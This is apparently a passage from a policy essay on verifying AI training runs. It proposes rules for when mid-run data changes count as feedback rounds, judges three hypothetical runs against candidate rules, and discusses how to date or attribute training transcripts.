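Developers often change their plans during a run for innocent reasons. If the loss suddenly jumps, as Yan and colleagues note it did in several earlier large runs, the developer may return to a checkpoint and skip some batches. If tests of a checkpoint suggest that the model needs more mathematics, the developer may change the data mixture. Either change is a small new round, because people are choosing the data in response to the model.

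Some changes allow far more feedback than others. Choosing 10 of the next 1,000 batches to remove conveys at most 78 bits, and choosing one of four mixtures filed in advance conveys two. New documents have no comparable limit, because they could contain the checkpoint's own rollouts. An amendment rule could treat the cases differently:

| Change | Condition | Counts as a round? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping batches by a formula in the original filing | No more than 1% of the data in total | No |
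| Removing bad data | The developer files the filter and applies it to all the remaining data | No, up to a yearly limit |
| Changing the mixture | The original filing lists the alternatives | No, up to a yearly limit |
| Adding documents | The developer files a new dataset | Yes, unless an outside party dates the documents before the first run |

Without the limit on the formula, a developer could write one that skips any batch to which the learner assigns low probability. Over a long run, this would favour text that resembles the learner's own output.

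For every other change, the developer would stop the run and file the checkpoint's hash, the test results that prompted the change and the exact edit. It would then wait for a new beacon value and reshuffle the remaining data, much as Choi and colleagues compute a new seed for each dataset in a sequence. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a day's wait on 10,000 chips costs $480,000 unless the developer can use them for something else, so it would have a strong incentive to file alternatives and formulas in advance.

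Kocur's program is a good model for removing data. It records every rejected file and the filter settings that excluded it. When he tightens a filter, the program reapplies it to the files he already has, and when he loosens one, it rechecks the files the stricter version excluded. A developer that followed this practice could not use a "quality filter" as an excuse for picking individual batches by hand.

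### Judging the three runs

The table applies each rule to the register, assuming that the developer chose its own data and that A's web pages have reliable dates.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| File all data before A begins | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Use only data that an outsider dates before 2 March | Passes | Passes | Fails unless an archive can date the transcripts |
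| Use no outputs from the developer's own models | Passes | Passes | Undecided without records of origin |
| Let a custodian choose the data | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Allow no feedback rounds | Passes | Passes | Fails unless the developer can clear the transcripts |
| Wait 30 days after a run before filing new data | Passes | Passes | Fails, after 14 days |
| Start from new random weights | Passes | Fails | Fails |

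A verifier shouldn't simply adopt every rule. Run B fails two of them, even though its demonstrations predate all of the developer's models and so cannot contain feedback. By contrast, run C would have passed a 30-day gap rule if the developer had waited another 16 days, even if B's model had written every transcript.

To clear C, the developer has to show that neither A nor B wrote the transcripts or helped select them. The most convincing evidence would be a timestamp from an independent party. For example, if the transcripts record calls to a telephone helpline and the helpline's operator timestamped them in February, neither model could have written them. The developer would also have to show that it used all the calls or chose the sample using a beacon value, since it could otherwise have used B to pick the calls.

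If the transcripts are newer, their authors would have to vouch for them. People who wrote demonstrations could sign each one, and the company behind an outside teacher model could confirm the model's answers and the prompts it received. The prompts matter because the developer might have asked the teacher to correct B's attempts.

Computing records are unlikely to resolve this question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking the declared uses of AI chips from finding undeclared ones. Its methods focus on thousands of chips running for months, but eight chips could generate all of C's transcripts in about 17 hours if each produced 2,000 tokens per second.

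Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Sampling from B might involve only two or three people, so silence from the rest of the staff would be weak evidence of compliance.

The developer could not clear the transcripts by filing them again and repeating all three runs from a new seed either, because the old B could still have written them. If the developer cannot date the transcripts or identify who or what wrote them, the verifier should count C as a round of feedback, though the developer could still release B.
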